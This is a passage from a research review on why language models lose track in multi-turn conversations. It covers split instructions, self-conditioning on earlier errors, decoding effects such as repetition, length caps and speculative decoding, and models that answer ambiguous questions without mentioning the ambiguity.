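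When the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with just two pieces, and adding more hardly mattered. A conversation of several turns did not lower performance by itself. GPT-4o translated a ten-sentence German document about as well when it received two sentences at a time (40.9 on a standard translation score) as when it received the whole document (35.9). Each new pair of sentences left the earlier translations valid, whereas the losses appeared in tasks where a new detail could change the whole answer.

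### Ability and unreliability

Laban and Hayashi had each model attempt each instruction ten times, so they could measure its ability separately from its consistency. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When instructions were given turn by turn, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst attempts at the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average.

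The small fall in aptitude means that models can still solve most of these tasks when the instruction arrives over several turns, not that they usually do. Four of the six tasks have answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose a model solves such a task in all ten attempts when it gets the full instruction, and in five out of ten turn by turn. Its aptitude is 100 both times, but its unreliability goes from 0 to 100, so the loss of half the correct answers appears entirely as unreliability.

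The spread is also evidence about origin. The same weights, given the same pieces, sometimes produced the right answer and sometimes didn't, so the difference arose during the conversation. Lowering the temperature did little to narrow the spread.

### From an early answer to a later error

Laban and Hayashi suggest that this happens because the model answers before it has all the details and fills the gaps with assumptions. Its answer then becomes part of the context, and when later details conflict with the assumptions, the model revises the old answer instead of starting again. In an invented example, a model is first told Jay's speed and target, and answers "three hours". It is then told about the melting, which makes the right answer five hours because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour. To reach that answer, the model has to discard a calculation that looked finished.

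The evidence for the separate links comes only from sorting the recorded conversations. In mathematics and Python, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model made its first full attempt in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This comparison doesn't hold the instruction fixed. When the opening of an instruction doesn't show how much is missing, the model might be more likely to answer early, and the instruction might also be harder to complete. The early answer would then be a symptom of the difficulty.

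The analysis of length is better controlled, because it compares conversations between the same model and the same simulated user about the same instruction. The fifth of conversations with the shortest replies averaged 40.7, and the fifth with the longest averaged 35.6. The gap was larger in Python (55.3 against 42.5) and reversed in tool calls (41.5 against 50.8). However, poor performance could be causing the long replies, because a conversation stops as soon as the model is right and answers tend to grow with each attempt.

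That growth is a form of over-generation. On the four tasks where the researchers measured it, the last answers in turn-by-turn conversations were between 20% and 300% longer than the answers to full instructions. Even correct answers were longer, with programs averaging 850 characters instead of 668 and database queries averaging 129 instead of 113. Selection is unlikely to explain the difference, because the instructions that models still solved in pieces were probably the easier ones, which should need shorter programs. The weights and the task were the same, so the conversation alone made the output longer.

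The link involving unstated assumptions is the least tested. Laban and Hayashi propose that long replies do harm because they contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user asked for, but they didn't count the assumptions. The evidence that models lose track of the middle of a conversation is more direct. In the summary task, where the user supplied new documents with each message, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary were to documents from the latest message, and only about 8% were to documents from the second or third.

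### Planting errors in the history

To show that a model's earlier mistakes cause later ones, researchers have to insert the earlier ones into the conversation themselves. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, the total after both is 57.

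Almost every model got the first step right. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the smaller ones tested, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. The same models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly for many turns, so the difficulty was in carrying the total forward.

The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each turn on whether the model had correctly updated the previous total, so an old mistake didn't count twice. This design separates the effects of context length and earlier errors, which are mixed together in an ordinary long conversation. When the history is entirely correct, any decline between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from the length of the context. Any difference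 at turn 100 between histories of the same length must come from their different shares of errors.

Both causes mattered. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history, and their accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Very large models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as errors increased. Scale therefore helped with long contexts but not with self-conditioning, the tendency to make more errors when the context contains earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues plausibly suggest that a model trained to continue text may continue a pattern of mistakes in its context, much as it learns a task from good examples in a prompt.

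Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3. These models can answer directly or reason first with the same weights, and with reasoning switched on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them toward correct results instead of likely continuations, which would fit the theory of exposure bias. Or it may help that the software deletes old reasoning from the history, so each turn starts without it. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Gemma 3 models that were told to think step by step still got worse as errors accumulated, so asking for reasoning wasn't enough.

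This seems to conflict with the results for split instructions, where the performance of the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 dropped about as much as that of the others, but the tasks make different demands. In the running-sum task, the user's messages leave nothing unspecified, and a model does well if its old answers don't mislead it. With a split instruction, it must also decide whether it knows enough to answer and combine details from many messages. Self-conditioning can therefore be only part of the reason that models get lost in conversation.

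It is uncertain how often self-conditioning occurs in practical work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated records of failed AI agents and judged that something like it contributed to about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of research questions), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They acknowledge that deciding whether an agent's step was correct in such tasks is a matter of judgement.

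Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested the effect of a single planted error. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, processed 400 records one at a time, doing a small sum for each and writing down how many records it had seen so far. Without intervention, it never miscounted in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one count in the history, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. In another 20 runs, a line before each message stated the last correct count, and the model returned to the right number within two steps every time.

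Text without errors could also disrupt the count. When Serval put a block of irrelevant prose and codes before each message, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while the small sums were about as accurate as before. A shorter block listing the codes already seen, which was meant to help with another part of the task, disrupted the count even more. The weights stayed the same and decoding always took the most likely token, so the added text caused the disruption. This evidence comes from one small model on an artificial task.

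### Results for newer models

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reused 414 of the split instructions on eight models, several of them recent. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with the complete instruction to 55.4% turn by turn, a relative loss of 40%. That is almost exactly the 2025 figure, but the results for one kind of task changed greatly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the newer models, first with the complete instruction and then turn by turn.

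| Model | Python functions | Mathematics | Tool calls | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 95 → 51 | 94 → 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 87 → 41 | 94 → 43 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 → 99 | 97 → 73 | 98 → 38 | 99 → 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 94 → 38 | 93 → 36 |

In Python, three of the four models lost three points or fewer, whereas GPT-4.1 had lost 24. Outside Python, there is no clear progress. The studies aren't strictly comparable, because Chen and colleagues scored only the final reply, while Laban and Hayashi counted a conversation as a success if the model was right at any point.

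The database results also look suspicious. Five of the eight models, from different companies and of very different sizes, solved 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks. Differences in ability would normally spread the scores out more, so something in the tasks or the marking may limit how high any model can score. If so, the 40% overstates how often models get lost in the conversation.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the user talks about the task without changing it. After two neutral questions, such as why the number of bags matters, accuracy fell by a further 4.4 points. When the user suggested a change and then withdrew it, accuracy was 8.1 points lower than in the plain turn-by-turn conversation. In one case, Jairus earned $0.80 a task and Jenny $0.50. The user proposed $0.90 for Jairus and then rejected the idea, but GPT-5.6 Luna still calculated with $0.90. The rejected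 content appeared in about 60% of the new errors that followed a withdrawn proposal. Four withdrawn proposals in a row lowered accuracy by an average of 21 points in four of the models.

This kind of error arises when the text contains a requirement that no longer applies, even without turn-taking. When the original request, the proposal and its rejection were in a single message, accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than with the request alone.

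Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found much smaller losses from late details. They compared details that arrive late, details that the user revises, and switches from one task to a related one. GPT 5.5 got these percentages right:

| Changes during the conversation | Mathematics | Database queries | Web-style search | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
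| None, one complete message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two late details | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two revised details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Late and revised details lowered GPT 5.5's scores only slightly, except in search, where late details lowered them by 19 points. There were only 50 software tasks, so a six-point difference there is three tasks. Switching tasks lowered scores more in mathematics and database work, possibly because the model had lost track of the request. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after two late details but only 82% after two switches.

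Some older and weaker models collapsed on software repairs. GPT 5.1's score fell from 72% to 0% with all six changes. It was limited to 100 tool calls per turn and spent nearly all of them searching through files instead of editing or testing. The 0% score depends on that limit, but searching that much is itself a form of over-generation by an agent.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) repeats the experiment with systems that look up documents before each reply. It covers 1.5 million conversations with ten models, using questions that need facts from several documents. When the system searched with everything the user had said so far, spreading a question over several turns lowered answer quality by 11.7% and raised unreliability by 47%. Quality fell by 16.3% when the system searched with only the latest message.

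Much of this loss came from rewording the question, not from spreading it over several turns. With a plain keyword search, rewording the question as a list of pieces lowered F1 by 11.7 points out of 100. Giving the pieces one at a time recovered 5.2 of those points, because each turn gave the system another chance to find the right document. With no search, rewording accounted for 2.5 of the 4 points lost. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Tack and colleagues included a concatenated condition, so some of the losses they report could also come from the wording.

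But rewording and failed searches don't fully explain why turn-by-turn conversations score lower. Handa and Azad selected pairs of conversations in which the system had found every necessary document both times, and the turn-by-turn version still scored 11.6 points lower. The models had all the facts in context but failed to combine them.

For recent models, the loss ranges from nothing measurable in some coding tasks to more than half of all correct answers in some tests of tool calls and database queries. The loss depends more on the kind of task and on how the user presents new information than on how well the model does with a complete instruction.

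### Users who never object

Liu, Zhu and colleagues object that these experiments count an unhelpful user's behaviour against the model. Suppose a model assumes that no snowballs melt and answers "three hours". A person who saw the mistake would probably point it out, but the simulated user moves on to the next piece without mentioning it. A model could reasonably take this as a sign that its assumption was right, as a human assistant might.

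The instructions for the simulated user support the objection. The version that Chen and colleagues adapted from the 2025 experiment describes the user as lazy and tells it not to be proactive or ask questions. Such a user can supply a missing fact but can't tell the model that it has misunderstood the request.

The results of Tack and colleagues point the same way. Their user introduces a late detail with a phrase such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which signals that the model's earlier answer may be out of date. With this warning, GPT-5.5 lost only 3 points in mathematics. Without one, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 on problems from the same collection. The two experiments also differ in the number of pieces and in other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best. Serval's reminders are cleaner evidence that outside correction works, though only for counting in a small model.

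Liu, Zhu and colleagues go further and attribute the failure to information missing from the context. This is true of the first turn, when the model can't know about the melting, but not of the last, when the user has revealed every piece. The concatenated condition shows that those pieces are enough for nearly full marks. By the last turn, the only thing still unclear is whether a new detail adds to the model's earlier answer or contradicts it, and the model can often work that out by comparing the two.

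Clear objections don't always solve the problem either. In Chen and colleagues' conversations, the user says "Ignore that revision", and models sometimes still follow the revision. But the user is rejecting their own proposal, not an assumption the model made. None of these experiments on split or changing requests includes a user who objects to the model's own wrong assumption, which is the case that would settle the argument.

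A real user may also fail to object because the assumption is invisible, as in the list of horror films and thrillers from the film database. The simulated user's passivity is realistic in such cases, because the model never states its assumption. Laban and Hayashi argue that their simulation is, if anything, too easy on the model, since the simulated user eventually supplies every detail and never gives up. Real users are more likely to correct a visible mistake but also more likely to leave out a detail for good, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than the simulated one.

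### Why the weights still matter

Changing only the conversation changed performance, so by the counterfactual test the context is a cause of the failures. The weights could also be a cause, because the same kind of conversation affects different models very differently. In Handa and Azad's test, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points on average when questions arrived in pieces, and Gemma-4-31B lost 0.7.

Changing a model's weights has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues trained four small models to respond to a full conversation as they would to the complete, up-to-date request. Accuracy on the turn-by-turn tests rose from 40% to 51%, although the users were no more forthcoming than before. Since training reduced the failures while the conversations stayed the same, the disposition behind them must lie at least partly in the weights.

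The order of events in a conversation supports this too. The model itself writes the early answer that later misleads it, and at that point its context contains only a vague request and no earlier mistakes. On database queries and tool calls, the models in the 2025 experiment usually attempted a full answer in their first reply, although they could have asked for details. The system prompt, which set up the task, may have encouraged this. The vague request triggers the guess, but the tendency to guess existed before the conversation began.

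These experiments compare finished models, so they can't show where in training that readiness comes from. Liu, Zhu and colleagues attribute it to training that rewards helpfulness, but they didn't vary the training. A direct test would give the same split instructions to public checkpoints from each training stage of a model such as Tülu 3 and record when in the conversation each checkpoint first attempts an answer.

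## Experiments that change how the output is sampled

Researchers can also change the decoding while keeping the weights and the conversation fixed. If a failure disappears, they still need to know whether the model had a better answer that the original decoding missed. Translation researchers found a way to check this in 2019.

### Search errors and model errors

A translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, and decoding searches for a likely one. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, distinguishes search errors, where decoding doesn't find the most probable translation, from model errors, where the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. Researchers can tell them apart by finding the most probable translation and reading it. If it is bad, that is a model error, which a more thorough search won't fix.

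There are normally far too many possible translations to check them all. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used a program that could abandon a partial translation as soon as it became less likely than the best complete one found so far, because each added token would only lower its probability further. They tested the program on translating 2,169 English sentences into German and used BLEU to score how closely the results matched a human translation. Beam search, the standard method at the time, extends several partial translations at once.

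| Decoding | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with ten candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was an empty string. This can happen because a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gives each of the 20 tokens in a good translation a probability of 80%, the whole translation has a probability of only 1.2%, which is lower than a 2% chance of stopping immediately. Ordinary decoding produced usable translations only because it did not find the empty ones.

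Stahlberg and Byrne then excluded translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence. Exact search still returned many less than half as long as the source, so the limit ruled out the shortest translations without removing the bias towards short output. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) gives an example in which the model ranked an empty translation first and the best translation tenth.

Chat assistants don't use exact search, and their answers are more often too long than empty, so these numbers don't apply to them. The distinction still matters because the model may still have the wrong probabilities when a change to decoding improves the output.

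### Why likely text repeats itself

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found a different problem, repetition, in open-ended writing. They had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web passages for up to 200 tokens and counted how many continuations ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. The share was 73.66% when decoding always took the most likely token and 28.94% with beam search, compared with 0.28% for human texts.

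Sampling from all the tokens almost eliminated the repetition but often produced nonsense, because the many unlikely tokens together have a substantial probability. The paper proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With that total set to 95%, the repetition rate was 0.36%, and the text was more coherent.

Decoding clearly mattered, since the weights stayed the same. But the loops from beam search weren't search errors, because the model assigned the repetitive text a higher probability per token than human text. A more thorough search for likely text would have moved even further from human writing. Each repetition of a phrase also made the next one more likely.

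It is less clear that the loops were model errors. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, although a typical sequence has about 60. A perfect model of the coin would therefore produce all heads if decoding always took the most likely outcome. Similarly, a good model of human writing might have a most probable continuation that no person would write. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that this is true of language in general, because people avoid saying the obvious.

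In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) instead blame the training objective, which they say makes models assign too much probability to repeats. They changed the training to make repeats less likely, and ordinary greedy and beam search then produced less repetitive text. Changing either training or decoding could therefore reduce the loops, so both count as causes by the counterfactual test.

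### Loops in reasoning models

Some later assistants rarely loop, but looping came back with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues found loops at low temperature in every open reasoning model they tested. At temperature 0, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76% of attempts at competition mathematics, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. Developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

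In one case, the researchers had QwQ-32B, the small model's teacher, continue the small model's text from just before it got stuck. The teacher also always picked the likeliest token, but it made progress and didn't loop. Changing the weights was enough to avoid the loop, even with the same context and decoding rule.

Pipis and colleagues trained small models on walks through an artificial maze to find out when a higher temperature fixes the underlying problem. Each walk went from a start point to a junction with five paths, only one of which led to the goal. In the first experiment, the training walks took one of the five paths, usually the right one, 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. The models couldn't learn which path was right, so they spread the 70% over all five, giving each about 14%. Going back was then the most likely move, so models that always chose the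 most likely move got stuck between the start and the junction.

Sampling at temperature 1 usually let the models escape the loops, but it didn't correct their failure to learn the right path. Their walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a model that had learned the task perfectly.

In the second experiment, the training walks chose among the five paths at random and went back only after a dead end. There was no right path to learn, but the models developed slight preferences. When the models always took the most likely token, these preferences led them back to the same dead ends repeatedly, and they reached the goal only 44% of the time. With sampling they reached it about 99% of the time, and at temperature 1 their walks were nearly the same length as the training walks (29.56 steps against 29.92). Decoding was the main problem here, because it imposed a preferred path that the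 training walks did not have.

Real reasoning models seem closer to the first case, since the small models still write longer solutions than their teachers at higher temperatures. However, the maze is much simpler than mathematics, and both mechanisms could operate in the same model.

### Temperature in long conversations

If random sampling caused models to get lost in conversation, lowering the temperature should make them more consistent. Laban and Hayashi tested this by running 40 of their instructions 20 times each under every condition. The table shows unreliability (the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction) with the simulated user's temperature at 1.

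| Model and condition | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full instruction | 17.8 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o, pieces in one message | 20.2 | 17.8 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o, turn by turn | 41.0 | 43.8 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, full instruction | 16.0 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, pieces in one message | 20.2 | 17.8 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, turn by turn | 49.8 | 46.8 | 51.0 |

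Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o's unreliability by 84% when it received the full instructions at once, but by only 22% when it received them turn by turn. With turn-by-turn instructions, the lower temperature did not make GPT-4o-mini more reliable.

Some of the remaining variation came from the simulated user. At temperature 1, it worded its messages differently each time, so the tested model wasn't always responding to the same conversation. When the user's temperature was also 0, GPT-4o-mini's unreliability fell from 51.0 to 30.5, while GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 31.8 to 29.7.

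Even with both temperatures at 0, the gap between good and bad runs was about 30 points. Temperature 0 should in theory give the same output every time, but small rounding differences in the hardware can change which token gets the highest probability. One different token early in a conversation can lead to a different answer, which the model then reads on every later turn. Either sampling randomness or a rounding error can start this process, but the large effect comes from how the model responds to its own earlier text.

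A model that makes the same wrong assumption in all 20 runs has an unreliability of zero, so a low temperature could reduce unreliability just by making the model consistently wrong.

Results from other tasks also suggest that temperature is a minor factor in drift. Sinha and colleagues report that temperature didn't affect the trends in the running-sum task, where accuracy falls as the number of turns grows. They checked this in ordinary runs, not in those with planted errors. Temperature does affect how well models follow a single set of instructions. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models did this best at intermediate temperatures.

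### Decoding that never stops

A model's reply ends when the decoding rule selects a special end-of-text token, which has a probability at every step like any other token. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proved that common decoding rules can run forever even when the model's probabilities guarantee that the text will end.

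Suppose the end token has a 1% probability at every step, and some other token always has a higher one. Sampling from all the tokens ends the text after 100 tokens on average, but always taking the most likely token never ends it. Nucleus sampling can also run forever if the end token always falls outside the set of likely tokens it samples from. In these cases, decoding produces endless text even though the model assigns it a probability of zero.

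The proof shows only that this can happen, so the researchers also measured how often it happens in trained models. With an older type of neural network, about 12% of continuations reached the 1,500-token limit when decoding always picked the most likely token, and none did when it sampled from the full distribution. A small GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, failed to stop within 500 tokens in 37.91% of cases.

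Changing GPT-2 so that the probability of stopping rises with every token made all its continuations end within the limit, but it also made the model worse at predicting text (its perplexity rose from 20.92 to 27.25; lower is better). For the older networks, keeping the end token among the candidates during sampling was usually enough.

This is less of a danger for current assistants, because SFT examples teach them where answers end, so the end token should usually be the most likely next token when an answer is complete. An assistant that adds three unneeded paragraphs and then stops has a different problem, since decoding selects the end token normally once the model gives it a high probability. The older failure is more relevant to loops, where the model may never reach a point at which stopping is likely.

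### What a length cap removes

Most systems also have a cap, which ends the reply after a fixed number of tokens. A cap reliably limits cost, but it always removes the end of a reply that exceeds it, whatever that part contains, because the model generates tokens in order without adjusting for the cap. If a reply has an unnecessary introduction before the answer, the cap can cut off the answer and leave the introduction.

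*Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to shorten three small, older models' replies to 330 questions. One method raises the end token's score as the reply gets longer. Decoding always takes the most likely token, so the reply matches the original until it stops. Another method is to ask the model for a complete answer of about 200 words. The full system, MinimalLM, combines both methods and allows an early stop only after a complete sentence or a closed code block. A separate model scored the replies from 1 to 10.

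| Method | Reduction in tokens | Replies cut off | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.7% | 8.42 |
| Higher score for the end token | 32.6% | 59.3% | 7.51 |
| Request for a short answer | 45.3% | 0.6% | 8.07 |
| MinimalLM | 47.6% | 0% | 8.04 |

When the researchers cut the original replies to save as many tokens as MinimalLM did, the replies scored 6.46. Trimming them back to the last complete sentence raised the score only to 6.82, because a reply can end on a complete sentence and still leave out most of the answer. In one case, the user asked for five examples, and the model with only the higher end-token score stopped in the middle of the third, after 390 tokens. MinimalLM gave all five in 421.

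Most of MinimalLM's savings therefore came from the request for a short answer, which is a change to the context. The request changes the answer from the beginning, while early stopping only shortens the one the model was already writing. But asking for a fixed length can also lengthen short replies. In a separate test on different subjects, MinimalLM made a short mathematics reply from Mistral-7B 42% longer, apparently because the original was well below the requested length.

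The scoring model wasn't very reliable at spotting missing content, and often flagged omissions that human readers didn't find. The comparison of cut-off replies is more trustworthy, because the rule used to identify them matched human judgments on all 96 replies checked.

*BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) also found that a reminder to be concise made most of the nine models tested, which included GPT-5, less likely to reach a cap of 5,000 tokens. But many of the prompts asked for enormous outputs, such as 1,200 trivia questions. A model that tries to supply them is following the request, so reaching the cap on such prompts isn't necessarily over-generation.

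### Serving software that makes replies longer

Software that speeds up a model can change the model's output without changing its weights or temperature. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The standard method accepts proposals at a rate that preserves the large model's probabilities. If the draft model proposes a token 50% of the time and the large model gives it a probability of 30%, the software accepts the proposal 60% of the time, so the token appears in 30% of outputs (0.5 × 0.6).

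Some newer methods save time by accepting more of the draft model's proposals. If the draft model proposed a token 50% of the time and the software accepted it 80% of the time, the token would appear in 40% of outputs, although the large model gives it a probability of only 30%. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, tested five such methods on six benchmarks with 12 pairs of large and draft models, and compared each of the 360 combinations with the standard method on the same prompts.

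At the loosest setting tested for each method, replies were 1.54 times as long on average. The median was 1.08, so a few extreme cases account for much of the average increase. Replies got longer in 248 of the 360 combinations. With Llama 3.1 8B, replies were 3.3 times as long on average with one draft model and 1.1 times as long with another.

Accuracy fell in 132 of the 144 combinations where length clearly increased and accuracy was measured. In reasoning models, most of the added text was reasoning, and on school mathematics it often came after the model had written the correct answer. Some models used their whole token budget without giving a final answer. In 114 combinations, the large model had to do more rounds of checking than with the standard method, even though accepting more proposals is meant to reduce them.

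This is some of the clearest evidence that decoding can cause over-generation, since the large model and the prompts stayed the same. Wang and colleagues trace part of the extra length to accepted tokens that had low probability under the large model. Their main tests used a temperature of 1. At Qwen3-8B's recommended 0.6, three of the methods no longer lengthened replies on two of the benchmarks, but another method still made them 1.5 times as long. A developer who sees longer replies after a software update should check how the software accepts tokens before retraining the model.

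### Sampling and silent guesses

Decoding has less influence on whether a model mentions that a request is ambiguous. As in the Annie example, random sampling can change which reading a user gets, but it rarely produces a clarifying question if the model assigns one a very low probability.

Sampling several replies and comparing them could still help software detect ambiguity. If the replies to "Who played Annie?" name two different actresses, the software could ask the user which film they mean. This only works if the model's probabilities still reflect both readings. When post-training has made one reading nearly certain, as Mo and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-7B, the replies will all agree, which will wrongly suggest that the question was clear.

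Length caps can make silent guesses more common. If a model names an actress, describes her career and only then says it assumed the question was about the 1982 film, a cap may cut off that statement and leave only the guess. The cap therefore has to leave room for the model to state its assumption, or the model has to learn to state it first.

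## Whether models notice ambiguity that they do not mention

A model can ask about an ambiguous request, or state its assumption, only if it detects that the request has more than one reading. If it can't detect this, it guesses silently because it lacks the ability to do otherwise. If it detects the ambiguity but answers without mentioning it, the more likely causes are the behavior that training rewarded and the kind of answer the prompt seemed to require.

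### Asking for an answer and asking for a judgement

Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of real search questions that people have checked for ambiguity. Of the questions they used, 575 had several readings. Each model only answered the questions in one run, and in another it judged whether each question was ambiguous and, if so, listed the readings. A separate model checked the answers from the first run for clarifying questions.

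Eight of the ten models labeled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. When the models had to answer the same questions, none asked for clarification more than 4.9% of the time, and seven answered in over 95% of cases. Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing".

Whether the models knew anything depends on how they judged the clear questions. A model that calls every question ambiguous catches all the ambiguous ones without being able to tell them apart from the rest. Balanced accuracy allows for this by averaging a model's accuracy on ambiguous questions with its accuracy on clear ones, so guessing scores 50%. The paper's figures give these values for six of the models:

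| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Balanced accuracy | Ambiguous questions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 62% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 59% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 55% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 62% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 54% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 51% | 1.9% |

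Across all ten models, balanced accuracy ranged from 51% to 62%, so the models had little knowledge of ambiguity to leave unmentioned. If GPT-4.1 had asked a clarifying question every time it judged one to be needed, it would have done so for 654 of the 1,000 questions, about 220 of which were clear.

The labels may partly explain these results. AmbigQA counts a question as clear if it has only one reading given certain Wikipedia passages, which the models did not see in this run. With the passages, balanced accuracy improved only slightly, to between 51% and 67%. The models also had trouble with questions that people had rewritten to have only one reading. Without the passages, GPT-4o called 65% of these ambiguous. The prompt told the model that it was an expert at analysing ambiguity, which may have made it more likely to call questions ambiguous.

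*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) also distinguishes between a question that is ambiguous in the world and one that is ambiguous to a particular model, which depends on what the model has learned. A model that has never learned of the 2014 film of *Annie* has no reason to ask which version the user means, so it isn't concealing an ambiguity when it doesn't mention that film.

Despite these objections, the models' answers do not match their judgements. Even if GPT-4.1's judgements were poor, it would have asked for clarification far more often had it acted on them. An appendix gives the models' accuracy with an option called "refuse if ambiguous" switched on. GPT-4o still answered 68.7% of the clear questions correctly, although it had judged 62% of them ambiguous. If it had refused all of those, it could not have scored above 38%. Assuming that the option did what its name suggests, GPT-4o's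 stated judgements of ambiguity have little influence on how it answers.

The behaviour figures are also flawed. The checking model recorded that GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions and almost never asked or refused, yet it labelled only 91.7% of the replies as plain answers. These labels are inconsistent, but even if every reply outside the 91.7% contained a question, GPT-4.1 would have asked less than one time in ten. A larger problem for studying silent guesses is that the labels have no category for answers that state an assumption, so "Aileen Quinn, in the 1982 film" would count as a plain answer.

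Su and Cardie suspect that human judges reward direct answers, which would explain the mismatch. The shortage of questions among preferred answers in training data makes this plausible, but the study did not test it. The study compared ten finished assistants from 2025 or earlier and included no base models or intermediate checkpoints.

Su and Cardie varied only the context. Adding the passages cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking from 4.9% to 2.4% and Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages can't reveal which reading the user had in mind, but they make the question easier to answer, and that seems to be enough to make the models ask less often.

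### Newer models, and prompts that invite questions

Models ask clarifying questions far more often when the task lists asking as an option. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) contains 173 questions about company accounts, such as "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" The answer is $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for the segment that includes Facebook and Instagram. At each step, the model could search the accounts, ask a simulated user a yes-or-no question, or answer.

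In the financial cases, GPT-4o asked at least one question 99.4% of the time and GPT-5-mini 96.0%. On 200 AmbigQA questions, where the models were also allowed to ask, GPT-4o asked 2.5% of the time and GPT-5-mini less than 1%. Each model's weights were the same in both tests, so the difference came almost entirely from the task and its instructions. Weights also matter, since Qwen3-8B asked in only 15% of the financial cases.

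The models asked often, but this did not mean that they had found the ambiguity. GPT-5's questions nearly always mentioned the right kind of ambiguity somewhere, but only 6% of its first questions were mainly about it. Models often asked about the reporting period instead. GPT-4o also failed to use the replies, and in 87% of its wrong attempts it was still requesting details after the user had answered. It got 4.6% of the questions right when it had to ask for the missing detail and 93.1% when the researchers supplied it. The first score is low partly because the researchers threw out questions whose intended reading a model could easily guess.

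Seven newer models each tried 50 of the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 got 46% right with search alone and 44% when it could also ask clarifying questions, and GPT-5.6 fell from 36% to 30%. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash improved, from 6% to 30%. Two people with financial training, who could ask one clarifying question each time, also got 30%. Getting a model to ask is therefore only part of the problem, and it may be the easier part for recent models.

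### Resolving ambiguity and detecting it

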